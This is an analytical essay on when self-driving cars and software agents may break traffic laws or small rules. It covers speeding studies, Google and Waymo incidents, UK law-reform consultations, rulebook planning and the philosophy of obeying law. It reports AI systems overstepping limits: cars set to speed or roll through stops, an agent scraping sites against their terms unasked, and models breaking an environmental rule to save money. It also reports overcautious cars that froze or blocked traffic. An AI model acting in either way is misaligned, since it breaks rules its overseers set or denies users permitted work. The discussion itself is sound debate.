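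There is a plausible mechanism. Suppose 20 cars per mile are travelling in one direction at 65 mph. A car that joins them at 65 is never overtaken, but at 60 mph about 100 cars an hour pass it, and at 55 mph about 200. In general, a car travelling at speed v overtakes or is overtaken N times an hour, where

N(v) = k ∫ |u − v| f(u) du,

k is the number of cars per mile and f(u) is the distribution of their speeds. As the engineer Ezra Hauer pointed out in 1971, N is smallest when v is the median speed. Each overtaking is a chance for someone to make a mistake, so matching the traffic reduces those chances.

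But the formula counts only encounters with cars going the same way, so it leaves out pedestrians, bends and trees. Driving slower also gives more time to react, and a car has 28% less kinetic energy at 55 mph than at 65. The mechanism matters most on motorways and very little on streets where children cross.

In Solomon's data, instruments measured the speed of ordinary traffic, but the speeds of the crashed cars were mostly estimates by drivers, witnesses or police. Errors in those estimates can produce a U-shaped curve even if slow driving is harmless. Suppose 2% of drivers travel at least 15 mph below the average and crash no more often than anyone else, so they should account for 2% of the crashed cars. If investigators wrongly add another 4% of crashed cars to that group, slow driving will look three times as dangerous as it is.

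Many of the slow cars had slowed down to turn, which every driver has to do, so their crashes are weak evidence about the risk of keeping to the limit. Later researchers who excluded turning vehicles found much less extra risk at low speeds. In the 1990s, Craig Kloeden and colleagues in Adelaide reconstructed the speeds of crashed cars and compared them with the speeds of other cars at the same places. In 60 km/h zones, the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, and drivers below the limit had no clear increase in risk.

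Large speed differences on a fast road probably cause some crashes. The evidence that a car is safer exceeding the limit when other drivers do is much weaker, and in towns most of the evidence suggests that it is more dangerous.

### Google's cautious cars

Google relied on this kind of research in 2014, when it programmed its self-driving test cars to exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph if surrounding traffic was speeding. Its lead software engineer, Dmitri Dolgov, said that keeping to the limit among much faster cars could be dangerous, according to ITS International's *Google’s self-driving cars can ‘exceed the speed limit to aid safety’* (2014). The British transport department replied that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars, according to the BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*. Unlike with a speed offset, nobody in the car chose the extra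 speed, and the car was meant to use it only when other cars were already speeding.

By July 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, had counted 14 crashes since 2009 in which another driver hit one of its cars, 11 of them from behind. This could mean that cautious cars surprise the people following them, but Urmson blamed distracted drivers. In one of these crashes, the Google car and two human drivers ahead of it had stopped short of a junction to avoid blocking it.

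Other problems came from caution that no law required. In 2009 a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept creeping forward. Google also limited its bubble-shaped prototypes to 25 mph. In November 2015 a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped one that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. California prohibits driving slowly enough to block normal traffic, unless obeying the law requires the low speed.

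The project became Waymo in 2016. By 2025 Waymo had made its taxis more assertive, because passive cars were holding up traffic in busy cities. Most assertive driving is legal, such as taking one's turn at a junction or moving into a reasonable gap. A Waymo taxi did make an illegal U-turn in San Bruno in 2025, but nothing indicates that the new driving style caused it.

### The San Francisco power cut

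On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Videos showed Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Some were blocking each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

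The law allowed the cars to cross, so obeying it did not cause the delays. California drivers must treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, which means they may go once they have stopped and it is their turn. Waymo designed its cars to do this, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, and with so many lights out at once, the requests piled up and some cars waited too long for an answer.

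A car that hesitates in a junction while it waits for permission is probably breaking the law against blocking traffic. Waymo addressed this by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively", which did not require letting them break any rule.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a failure like Waymo's, regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake is a better test of strict compliance than the outage, because the only safe way out might be the wrong way down a one-way street. More decisive driving wouldn't help a car whose software ruled that out.

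### Pavements, speed limits and crowds

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2018), British public bodies that recommend legal reforms, asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within the tolerance police allow, or "edge through" pedestrians. According to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*, they meant these as examples of the wider question of when such vehicles should be allowed, or even required, to depart from the rules.

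The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission received 178 responses from carmakers, insurers, lawyers, campaigners and members of the public, and give the results in *Automated Vehicles* (2019).

| Proposed exception | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 56% in favour |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 52% in favour |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving | 124 | 37% in favour |
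| Exceed the speed limit within the police tolerance | 123 | About half said never, half said sometimes |
| Edge through pedestrians | 125 | About 60 strongly against, about 30 in favour |

People chose whether to respond, so their answers are not estimates of public opinion. Their reasons are more useful, especially those about whether a car can recognise when an exception applies.

Mounting the kerb to let an ambulance pass is much easier for a self-driving car than swerving onto it to avoid a crash, because the car can first check for people and then move slowly. A bus industry group suggested a maximum of about 5 km/h. For swerving, Transport Systems Catapult, a British research centre, warned that the sensors might not detect people coming out of buildings or gardens, and that hitting the kerb could make the car difficult to control. It expected swerving to be the best option only extremely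 rarely on 30 mph streets. Volvo suggested that a car that can't deal with conflicts on the pavement should stay off it.

The infrastructure company Amey gave the example of a car that is overtaking a lorry doing 56 mph on a two-lane motorway when it detects a broken-down lorry ahead in its own lane. Amey thought the car might have to exceed the speed limit to get past in time.

As a rough check on the example, suppose the car is doing 70 mph, the British motorway limit, and has to gain another 30 metres on the moving lorry before it can pull in. At a steady 70 it needs about 150 metres of road, and if it accelerates briskly to 80 it needs about 110. With hard braking on a dry road and a one-second reaction time, it can stop in about 100 metres. So wherever there is room to speed past, there is also room to stop, although stopping in the fast lane has its own dangers.

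On a wet road, stopping could take about 150 metres, so speeding up might well be the better choice if the broken-down lorry were 120 metres away. But if the car had only 120 metres of visibility, it was already going too fast for the conditions. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a road safety charity, made this objection in general terms, saying that designers should program cars to avoid such situations. That would prevent many of these emergencies but not all, because the lorry might have broken down only a second earlier.

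Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles interact with pedestrians, used game theory to argue for the proposal that cars edge through pedestrians. If people know that a car will always stop for them, they can step out in front of it at no risk, and in a busy street the car may never move. Fox concluded that there must be some small chance that the car will hit them or impose some other penalty. The problem is real, but the penalty could be a loud warning, or a spray of water, which one consultancy suggested for the sake of debate. A car can also creep forward and still stop before it touches anyone. So Fox's argument doesn't show that cars must be allowed to injure people.

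### Will the exception spread?

Transport Systems Catapult warned that any tolerance for speeding would "effectively become the new limit", because carmakers would compete to make their products attractive. Tesla later asked for a far larger tolerance than the 10% plus 2 mph that British respondents were discussing, which gives the warning some support.

Exceptions can also spread because each one resembles the next. In a poll of 2,201 members of the RAC, a British motoring organisation, 85% would let an automated vehicle exceed the speed limit for safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision. 75% would allow it to avoid braking sharply where a lower limit begins, and 68% would allow it to maintain traffic flow. Maintaining traffic flow has the least support but would apply most often, since many drivers speed whenever the road allows it. If that were allowed, an exception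 written for rare emergencies would cover much of everyday driving.

Sometimes it is better to change an unsafe rule for everyone. Zurich Insurance told the commissions that safety had improved on the A9, a main road in Scotland, after the speed limit for lorries rose from 40 to 50 mph. If 40 mph was dangerously slow, raising the limit solved the problem without leaving each driver or carmaker to decide when to exceed the old one.

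The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission did not settle the three questions. They decided that precise rules for every situation were impossible, and in *Automated Vehicles* (2022) they recommended a forum where regulators and developers could work out how road rules should apply. Of the 75 people and organisations who had answered a question about this idea, 71 agreed. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, thought a precise digital code was possible, and wanted cars to be able to depart from the rules when this was safe and would avoid a collision.

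The British government's draft safety principles, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), first require cars to follow traffic laws, including speed limits, and state no exception. Other principles require the car to act to avoid harm and to reduce it when danger arises, but the draft doesn't explain which principle comes first if they conflict. The final version should reach Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). UN News reported that the UN regulation for driverless systems requires them to follow traffic rules and to drive at least as well as a competent human. Those requirements could also conflict, because a competent human occasionally breaks a rule to avoid a crash.

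### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. It relies on a rulebook, which is a set of driving rules with an order of priority. For each rule, the software measures how badly a possible manoeuvre would violate it. One manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more badly, it violates a higher-priority rule less badly.

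The order need not cover every pair. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), two rules can have equal priority, or the designer can leave them unranked against each other. The example below uses a simple list of invented rules, from the most to the least important:

1. Do not hit anyone or anything.
2. Keep at least 1 metre from people and stopped vehicles.
3. Do not stay stuck behind an obstruction for more than 60 seconds.
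4. Do not cross a solid line.
5. Arrive as soon as possible.

A parked car is blocking the lane, and a solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. The car will leave after 11 minutes, but a safe gap in the oncoming traffic will open after 20 seconds.

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Clearance too small by | Stuck beyond 60 seconds | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the parked car to leave | No | 0 | 600 s | 0 | 660 s |
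| Squeeze past inside the lane | No | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 | 5 s |
| Cross the line at once | Yes | 0 | 0 | 5 s | 5 s |
| Cross the line in the gap | No | 0 | 0 | 5 s | 25 s |

Crossing at once causes a collision, squeezing past leaves too little clearance, and waiting leaves the car stuck for far too long. Crossing in the gap is the best option because, although it breaks the rule about the line, every alternative does worse on a more important rule.

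Suppose the car ahead has only stopped at a red light and will move in 40 seconds. Waiting breaks none of the first four rules, so the software waits. Crossing the line would save time, but saving time has the lowest priority, so no amount of time saved can justify crossing.

Many planning systems add up weighted penalties instead, so a user's setting can make the car break the law. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for each second over the line and 1 point for each second of delay. Crossing for five seconds adds 500 points, so the car won't do it to save 35 seconds at a red light. If the user selects a "hurry" profile that multiplies the delay penalty by 20, waiting those 35 seconds adds 700 points, and the car crosses. With a fixed ranking, the designer can let users change how heavily the car weighs delay without letting them cause violations.

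A rulebook still depends on what the car perceives. If the software mistakes a queue for a row of parked cars, it may needlessly drive into the oncoming lane. The designer also has to choose the 60 seconds and decide how much risk counts as breaking the first rule. Crossing into the other lane always carries a tiny chance of a crash, so if any chance counts as a violation, the car will wait until the parked one leaves. The same kind of excessive caution got Google's car stuck in 2009.

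### When breaking the rule is legal

Crossing the line in this example would usually be legal in Britain, where drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the way is clear. Florida has a similar exception for obstructions. Traffic law contains many such exceptions. For example, police can wave drivers through a red light. A car programmed never to cross a solid line would be stricter than the law, so some of the supposed danger of strict compliance comes from leaving out the exceptions.

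Many legal systems have a necessity defence for emergencies that legislators did not list. It excuses or justifies breaking the law when doing so was needed to avoid a greater harm. The conditions vary, but courts usually ask whether the danger was immediate, whether it could have been avoided lawfully, and whether the response was proportionate. English courts recognise a similar defence for drivers who face death or serious injury. In *R v Willer* (1986), the Court of Appeal quashed the reckless driving conviction of a man who had driven on to a pavement to escape a gang threatening to kill him and his passenger.

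In *People v. Dover* (1990), the Supreme Court of Colorado held that a lawyer's being late for a court hearing was not an emergency that excused his driving at 80 mph in a 55 mph zone.

It is less clear how necessity applies to a self-driving car. The driver in *Willer* reacted to a threat, whereas a carmaker decides, perhaps years in advance, that its cars may mount the pavement. PACTS found it hard to see how a maker could escape liability after deliberately programming a car to break the law. But a maker could also face a claim if its car hit a child because the software would never mount the pavement, even an empty one. Under Britain's 2024 Act, a self-driving car commits a traffic infraction if its behaviour would be an offence by a human in control, assuming nothing can be proved about that human's state of mind. A necessity defence usually depends partly on what the driver believed,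 so courts may have to decide how much of the defence still applies.

A 2021 German law requires a driverless car to stop safely if it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The car can then suggest a manoeuvre for a human supervisor to approve. This leaves the judgement with a person and makes it harder for exceptions to spread. But waiting for approval takes too long when a child is in the road, and a city-wide emergency could produce the same backlog of requests that stranded Waymo's taxis.

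### Danger and hurry

The safety argument supports an exception that lasts only as long as the danger, not a setting that someone chooses to save time. The International Underwriting Association, an insurers' group, made this distinction in its response to the commissions. It would accept an automated vehicle speeding up to finish overtaking when that was safer than braking sharply, but not exceeding the limit "at the request of a user".

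A speed offset can't be justified as a response to danger, because the driver chooses it before any danger exists. The justification is even weaker for the profile that allowed Tesla's rolling stops, since the car was supposed to roll through only when nobody was near, which is when stopping is safest.

Matching the speed of traffic is harder to classify. Google's 2014 rule allowed speeding because of other cars rather than a passenger's impatience, and its stated purpose was safety. But traffic can stay heavy and above the limit for hours, so the car would be treating a normal condition as an emergency. As with Tesla's speed functions, the maker would have to show that its cars crash less with the extra speed than without it, and Solomon's curve is too weak as evidence for that.

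A regulator can check whether a maker's cars use the emergency exception only in emergencies. UN News reported that cars under the new UN regulation must record safety data and that makers must keep monitoring their performance on the road. The exception is probably working as intended if the records show that a car used it twice in a million kilometres, with a hazard present both times, but a car that used it every weekday during the morning commute was probably using it to save time.

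The same distinction can apply to software agents, although this is an inference and regulators have not decided the question. A user who wants prices from an online shop is in no danger, so the agent has no safety reason to ignore the shop's terms. It might have one if the user had just swallowed a medicine, the agent needed to check whether it was on a recall list, and no permitted source was as quick. Refusing requests that break no rule is a separate fault, closer to the hesitation of the stranded taxis than to strict obedience.

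The hardest cases are requests to speed because someone is in danger. A passenger in a driverless taxi who thinks he is having a heart attack may tell it to get to the hospital as fast as it can. The software can't easily check the claim, and if saying "emergency" makes the car go faster, some people who are merely late will say it. The benefit may also be smaller than it seems. Over 10 km, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves two minutes at most, and less with traffic lights. The taxi could call an ambulance and drive to meet it, or take the passenger to hospital at the legal speed while a human operator listens in and decides whether to let the car go faster. On a remote road with no ambulance nearby, the passenger would have a much better case for speeding.

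## Whether there is a duty to obey trivial laws, and whether it binds an agent

A driver reaches a stop sign at three in the morning. The road is straight and well lit, and there are no other people, cameras or police around. Stopping would protect nobody, and there is no emergency to justify rolling through. If the driver still has a reason to stop, it is that the law requires it.

Some people think that is reason enough. The Society Pages' *Three in the morning, Dad, good citizen* quotes a poem by Bruce Hawkins about a father who has driven 900 miles, comes to a traffic light at three in the morning, and stops. When his child chides him, he replies that civilization depends on people who do this.

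Philosophers call the duty he has in mind political obligation. They usually claim only that it is *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless a stronger reason outweighs it. In 1973, M. B. E. Smith denied that people have even a prima facie duty to obey the law as such. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Smith, “Is There A Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?”*, go through his argument step by step. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, took a similar position in *The Authority of Law* (1979) and defended it against critics in *The Obligation to Obey* (1985).

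Both men accept that people often have good moral reasons to do what a law requires, but they deny that "it is the law" is always one of those reasons, even in a just state. The duty they deny would cover every law on every occasion, so one clear exception would refute it.

### Consent

The oldest argument for the duty is that citizens have promised to obey, if only tacitly, and people should keep their promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, Socrates gives an early version in Plato's *Crito* when he says that his long residence in Athens committed him to its laws.

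Smith denied that citizens have promised to obey the law. To promise, a person must intend to communicate a promise, and most citizens never intend to communicate one. Voting doesn't establish consent either, because if people who abstain also count as consenting, nobody can refuse, and consent that nobody can refuse is meaningless. Raz recalled that he took an oath of this kind only once, during national service, when refusing would have meant a court martial, and he didn't think it bound him.

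Consent looks more promising as a basis for a duty to obey traffic law, since nobody has to apply for a driving licence. But applicants show that they know the rules, which is different from promising to follow all of them, and people in places without buses can hardly do without a licence. Even a sincere promise might not apply when the road is empty. In *The Right to Disobey*, Feinberg (1989) reviewed a book by the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who thought that no thoughtful person could sincerely swear to obey all laws on all occasions.

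### Fair play

John Rawls based the duty on fairness to other citizens. As the MIT notes present it, the argument runs:

1. A just cooperative scheme produces its benefits only if nearly everyone obeys its rules.
2. Obeying costs each person something.
3. Someone has received the benefits and intends to go on receiving them.
4. That person therefore treats the others unfairly by refusing to obey.

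Robert Nozick objected that people can't create a debt by forcing a benefit on someone. In his example, neighbours set up a public address system that entertains the whole street and expect everyone to take a turn running it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* gives A. John Simmons's answer, that accepting a benefit may create an obligation but merely receiving one can't. This distinction is a problem for the state in general, because nobody can easily avoid being defended by an army, but less of a problem for traffic law, since drivers choose to use the roads.

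Smith and Raz deny that the conclusion follows when disobedience affects nobody. Raz wrote that it can't be unfair to perform "innocuous acts" that harm no one and don't impede any public good. The MIT notes point out that Smith seems to assume that nobody suffers unfairness without suffering harm. That is doubtful, because someone who rides a half-empty train without a ticket harms no other passenger but still exploits the people who paid.

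Feinberg agreed that harmless free-riding can be unfair, and he counted most traffic offences as examples. But he made an exception for running a red light on empty streets late at night with perfect visibility. He reasoned that a free rider gains only because other people follow the rule. A driver who illegally uses a bus lane gets ahead because everyone else stays out of it, whereas the driver at the empty junction saves the same few seconds whether or not anyone else ever stops.

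By this test, it is less fair for an agent to collect prices against an online shop's terms than for a car to roll through a stop sign. The agent gets quick answers partly because other visitors don't flood the site with requests. Feinberg was not writing about software, but his test suggests that a breach can be less dangerous than a rolling stop and yet be less fair.

### Democratic authority

Another argument for a duty to obey the law is that people disagree about what the rules should be, and a democracy gives each of them an equal say in choosing. Anyone who ignores the result because they would have chosen differently claims more than an equal say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this democratic conception as one of five accounts of legitimate authority.

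The best argument for stopping on the empty road is probably that a driver who rolls through a stop sign is making a decision the road authority took away from drivers. Where drivers may decide for themselves whether they need to stop, authorities use a "yield" or "give way" sign instead.

Raz replies that lawmakers have to simplify. They write rules that ordinary people can understand and officials can enforce, and someone who doesn't face those problems may sometimes have no reason to follow the simplified version. The driver can agree that the junction needs a stop sign, and even that the authorities were right not to exempt empty roads, but still see no point in stopping tonight.

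Lawmakers may not want literal obedience. Greenawalt imagined a legislature that wants to stop professional gamblers but bans all gambling for money because a narrower law would be hard to enforce. The legislature trusts prosecutors to leave friendly poker games alone. In Greenawalt's view, friends who play for money are not defying what the law really demands.

It is harder to tell whether stop signs are like this. Custers (2023) notes in *The right to break the law?* that authorities now turn off many traffic lights at night where there is hardly any traffic. So authorities sometimes relax rules for empty roads. Where they haven't, they may have decided that drivers should still stop, or they may never have considered the question.

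### How much of the duty is left

Smith proposed two tests of how serious a duty is. The first is whether an act that breaches only that duty is seriously wrong, and rolling through the empty junction seems at most a minor wrong. The second is whether breaching the duty makes an already wrong act much worse, and murder is hardly any worse for being illegal. Smith concluded that a duty to obey the law would be so weak that people might as well ignore it.

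The MIT notes raise two fair objections. The stop sign example may beg the question, because the father in the poem wouldn't share Smith's intuition about it. And illegality makes a much bigger difference to tax evasion than to murder, since without a tax law there would be nothing to evade.

Raz allowed more room for duties that the law creates. He described three typical situations in which an ordinary citizen ought to obey:

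- The government knows better. Someone who uses dangerous tools at work should follow safety rules written by experts.
- The law coordinates people. If everyone has barbecues in a beauty spot, one person's restraint achieves nothing, but a ban that might reverse the trend gives each person a reason to stop.
- Disobedience would weaken a good government. Blocking the road to a nuclear power plant might encourage others to force the government's hand in the same way.

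None of these applies straightforwardly to the empty road. The engineers who put up the sign know the junction's crash record, but the driver can see whether a car is coming tonight. The driver also has nobody to coordinate with. Raz pointed out that offences nobody learns about generally don't make government less effective.

But the driver may be wrong that the road is empty, especially after 900 miles. If someone would make fewer mistakes by always stopping than by judging each junction separately, they have a good reason to always stop. This is the most practical reason for the father's habit, and it depends on how well he judges junctions.

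Raz also thought that people can come to respect the law because it belongs to their community, much as friends owe each other loyalty. A person with this attitude feels that breaking the law for convenience betrays the community, even when it harms nobody. Raz considered the attitude valuable if the community deserves it, but he denied that anyone has a duty to adopt it. The father seems to have this attitude and his child doesn't, and it would be strange to attribute it to a car.

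### Does the user's latitude pass to the agent?

Suppose the sceptics are right, and a user does nothing wrong by rolling through an empty junction. Then there is a simple argument that an agent may do it too. People may generally do with a tool what they may do without one, and an agent is a tool. If an adult is willing to risk the fine but the car refuses, its designer has overruled the owner and treated an excusable breach as inexcusable.

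Raz's point about expertise could even give the agent more latitude than the user. He wrote that the law would have no authority over the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals on matters of drug safety. Similarly, a car that sees in every direction and never gets tired might have less reason than its owner to defer to a stop sign. But this depends on how well the car sees, and the Tesla that displayed a limit of 50 on Brussels streets where the limit was 30 had no good reason to override the sign.

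The driver also decides at the junction, after seeing that it is empty, whereas a user who chose "rolling stops" from a menu on Monday can't know whether a junction will be empty on Thursday. The user has therefore delegated the judgement that made the breach excusable, as well as the driving.

An agent also lacks some of what restrains people. O'Keefe and colleagues list fear of prison, damage to reputation, the unpleasantness of litigation and personal morality, none of which an AI agent has by default. They were writing about agents that work for governments, but the point also applies to small offences. Fines for these can be low partly because people have other reasons to behave, such as not wanting to frighten a passenger or be seen by a neighbour. In a supervised car, the user still faces the ticket but can avoid embarrassment by blaming the software. In a driverless taxi, the passenger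 avoids both. This is a good reason to build restraint into the software or to penalise the company, but it doesn't make rolling through the empty junction wrong.

A third objection is that other people never agreed to the risk. This is true, but they didn't agree to it when a human was driving either. Their lack of consent limits what users may choose, but it doesn't explain why an agent should be stricter than its owner.

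### One decision, ten million stops

The strongest reason to treat an agent differently from a person is that a single decision by its designer applies to every copy. Suppose a rolling stop at an apparently empty junction has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of injuring someone whom a full stop would have spared. Over n rolling stops, the expected number of injuries is np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

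| | Rolling stops | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver, once | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| One driver, twice a day for 50 years | 36,500 | 0.04 | 3.6% |
| A fleet, in one day | 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Five million cars that each roll through two stop signs a day would be such a fleet. The federal investigation of FSD covers more than half that many Teslas.

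Scale alone doesn't make each rolling stop worse. If ten million human drivers each rolled through one stop sign a day at the same risk, they would also injure about ten people. The time saved grows in proportion too. At three seconds per stop, the fleet saves about 8,300 hours a day, or 830 hours for each injury, and the ratio is the same for a single driver. Over 50 years, that driver saves 30 hours and runs a 1-in-28 chance of injuring someone, so the time saved isn't worth the risk even for one driver.

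A driver who rolls through once can reasonably expect that nobody will get hurt, but a designer who enables the feature across the fleet can expect ten injuries by tomorrow night. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly warned in 1984 that nuclear engineers must not ignore one-in-a-million risks, because a power station has many components and runs for many days.

The designer also can't rely on the excuses that Raz's account allows an individual. One person's barbecue made no difference to the countryside, but a company that controls millions of cars can change how traffic behaves. Every customer can also infer from a menu setting that the maker thinks the rule is optional, whereas nobody learns of a lone driver's offence at three in the morning. Smith answered the question "what if everyone did that?" well by pointing out that many harmless acts would be disastrous if everyone did them,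 such as eating food without producing any. But the question isn't hypothetical for the designer of a fleet, whose decision applies to every car in it.

Copies also share their mistakes. If an update makes the software worse at detecting cyclists in dark clothing, every car gets worse on the same night, and a risk of one in a million could become one in a hundred thousand. That would mean a hundred injuries a day until somebody noticed. But the company could measure the rate within days and correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

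The argument from scale doesn't apply to a breach that carries no risk and no harm that builds up, because repeating it millions of times still does no physical harm. Refusals also repeat across all the copies of an agent, so a designer who forbids a harmless act inconveniences millions of people without preventing any harm. The argument therefore supports strictness about stop signs and speed limits much more than strictness about opening a letter addressed to a previous tenant who would be happy for the user to read it.

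### If nobody could break the law

If every agent refused every illegal order, people who rely on agents would live under something close to perfect enforcement. Custers argues that this would stop law from developing. Legislators and courts often learn that a rule is outdated when people break it, officials stop enforcing it, or a defendant challenges it. Technology that prevents breaches removes those signals. He compares breaches to genetic mutations, which a species needs in order to adapt, although most are no improvement.

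His example is blasphemy. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and a good number later repealed them. In *The Value of Breaking the Law*, Schneier quotes a similar argument about Minnesota, which legalised same-sex marriage in 2013 but had effectively outlawed homosexuality until 2001. If the police had caught every offender, there might have been nobody left to campaign.

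Speed limits are closer to stop signs than these cases are. American traffic engineers have often set limits by measuring the speed that 85% of drivers on a road don't exceed. If that speed is 62 mph in a 55 mph zone, it counts as evidence that the limit is too low. If software held every car to 55, the measurement would be 55 whatever drivers thought of the limit. A fleet that speeds by default would distort the measurement upward, and limits would start to reflect the maker's software.

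Custers calls the idea that citizens have a right to break the law a contradiction in terms. He wants police officers and judges to decide when to overlook a breach, and to give reasons when they do. That works for speed cameras, where a person can review each case, but not for a car that never speeds, because there is no breach to overlook. If his worry about prevention is right, ordinary people must still be able to break the law sometimes.

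Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. They argue that officials who automate one stage should keep the others slow and human to preserve some leniency. If cameras detect the offences, for instance, people should review the evidence or hear appeals. They reason that legislators wrote most laws assuming police would catch few offenders and forgive some of those.

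In an earlier experiment, they found that a system that sampled speed continuously could issue a typical driver more than 500 tickets during a one-hour commute. The route never had more than two police cars on it. At $100 a ticket, the driver would owe over $50,000 for the trip. This is a strong argument against automating fines that were designed to be issued occasionally. It applies less to agents that obey the law, since a car that never speeds gets no speeding tickets.

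Public reaction to automated enforcement suggests that people value some leeway in how laws are enforced. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that Zurich scrapped a speed camera on Langstrasse after issuing millions in fines. In 2018 the Iowa Senate voted to ban traffic cameras. According to Custers, supporters of the ban wanted drivers to have "a sporting chance" of getting away with a violation, while opponents predicted more deaths.

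Such reactions don't prove that the rules were bad. A camera can collect millions in fines because the limit is too low, because drivers miss the signs, or because they ignore a sensible limit. Wanting a sporting chance of avoiding a fine is odd if the limit is right, but it makes more sense if drivers believe the authorities set it low expecting everyone to exceed it. In that case, strict enforcement effectively lowers the limit.

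An agent that refuses is also a much weaker restraint than a camera, because users can still break the rule themselves. Some breaches will therefore continue, and legislators will hear about them. But users lose the ability to break the rule themselves in a car without pedals, or once they depend on agents for tasks they can no longer do alone.

### Repeal and equal treatment

The obvious reply to Custers is that a democracy should repeal bad laws openly rather than rely on people to break them. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, despite its title, includes the argument that frustration with fully enforced bad laws could push lawmakers to improve them. Ulysses S. Grant made a similar point in his 1869 inaugural address, calling strict enforcement the best way to get a bad law repealed.

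This reply works best for laws that annoy people with political influence. Gay men in Minnesota could not count on public frustration with the law that criminalised them. But motorists are numerous and vote, so it is quite strong for minor traffic rules. Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982, and other states have followed. Legislators can also make a formal exception for empty roads at night.

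The other reply is that leniency is unfair because it depends on who is asking for it. Hartzog and colleagues concede this, and quote the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh on police officers who stop minority drivers mainly because of their race. Officers often use a trivial violation as a pretext to look for evidence of something else. Joh argued that automated enforcement could sharply reduce such stops. A car that never commits the trivial violation also gives officers one less excuse to stop the driver.

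Software that refuses to break the law doesn't necessarily treat people equally, however. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that has learned on its own that men commit more violent crime, and so refuses a man a request it would have granted a woman. Designers create a different inequality when they offer law-breaking as a setting, because a speed offset is available only to people who can afford the car, whereas a police officer's leniency is free.

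## What software agents do when asked to break small rules

So far, software agents have refused illegal orders much less consistently than the worry about perfect enforcement assumes. In two experiments from 2026, language models mostly refused to help people get around absurd or unjust rules, but models from some of the same families readily broke an environmental regulation to save money on printer toner. What counts as illegal is also less clear for a software agent than for a car.

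### Four small requests

Suppose a user asks an agent to collect prices from a shop whose terms forbid automated collection, buy six concert tickets when the seller allows four, backdate a late form to the day it was due, and get a copy of a paywalled research paper without paying. The law treats these four requests very differently, though many people would call them all trivial.

| Request | Breach of contract? | Other civil wrong? | Crime? |
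|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data against a site's terms | Yes, if the user accepted the terms | Possibly, if the data is personal or the site goes down | Rarely for public pages, possibly behind a login |
| Buy more tickets than allowed | Yes | In the US, if the agent gets round the seller's technical controls | In Britain, if the buyer uses software and wants to profit |
| Backdate a form | Sometimes | Possibly, if someone loses money by relying on the date | Often, if the date is meant to deceive an official |
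| Copy a paywalled paper | Often, under the publisher's terms | Usually, as copyright infringement | Rarely for a single copy |

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting data from pages anyone can view probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. But later that year a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

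When an agent breaks a minor rule, the user hasn't always asked it to. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who asks an AI agent to do market research for a start-up. The agent begins scraping websites. The founder never mentioned the sites' terms of service, and if the agent breaks them, it has chosen illegal means for a lawful task.

Whether exceeding a ticket limit breaks the law or only a condition of sale depends on facts the agent may not know. A fan who places two orders of three by hand has probably only broken a condition of sale. In the United States, the BOTS Act of 2016 prohibits getting round the technical controls a seller uses to enforce its limit, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties. Britain made it an offence in 2018 to use software to exceed a ticket limit for financial gain. So whether an agent helps commit a crime by following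 the instruction "get me six" could depend on whether the user is a fan or a tout.

Backdating a document takes only a few keystrokes, but it may be the most serious of the four. Two people who reach an agreement on 1 March and sign it on 5 March may openly state that it takes effect from the earlier date. But someone who knowingly gives a US federal agency a false date on a point that matters can go to prison for up to five years. Judged by their penalties, neither this law nor the one against opening a previous tenant's letter is minor.

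Copying the paper is usually a civil matter between the user and the publisher. In American law it is a crime only if the infringement is wilful and either commercial or on a larger scale than one article. The user can often get the paper lawfully, such as by downloading a free version from the author's website or emailing the author. An agent that looks for a lawful copy is more useful than one that simply refuses.

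### Amazon v. Perplexity

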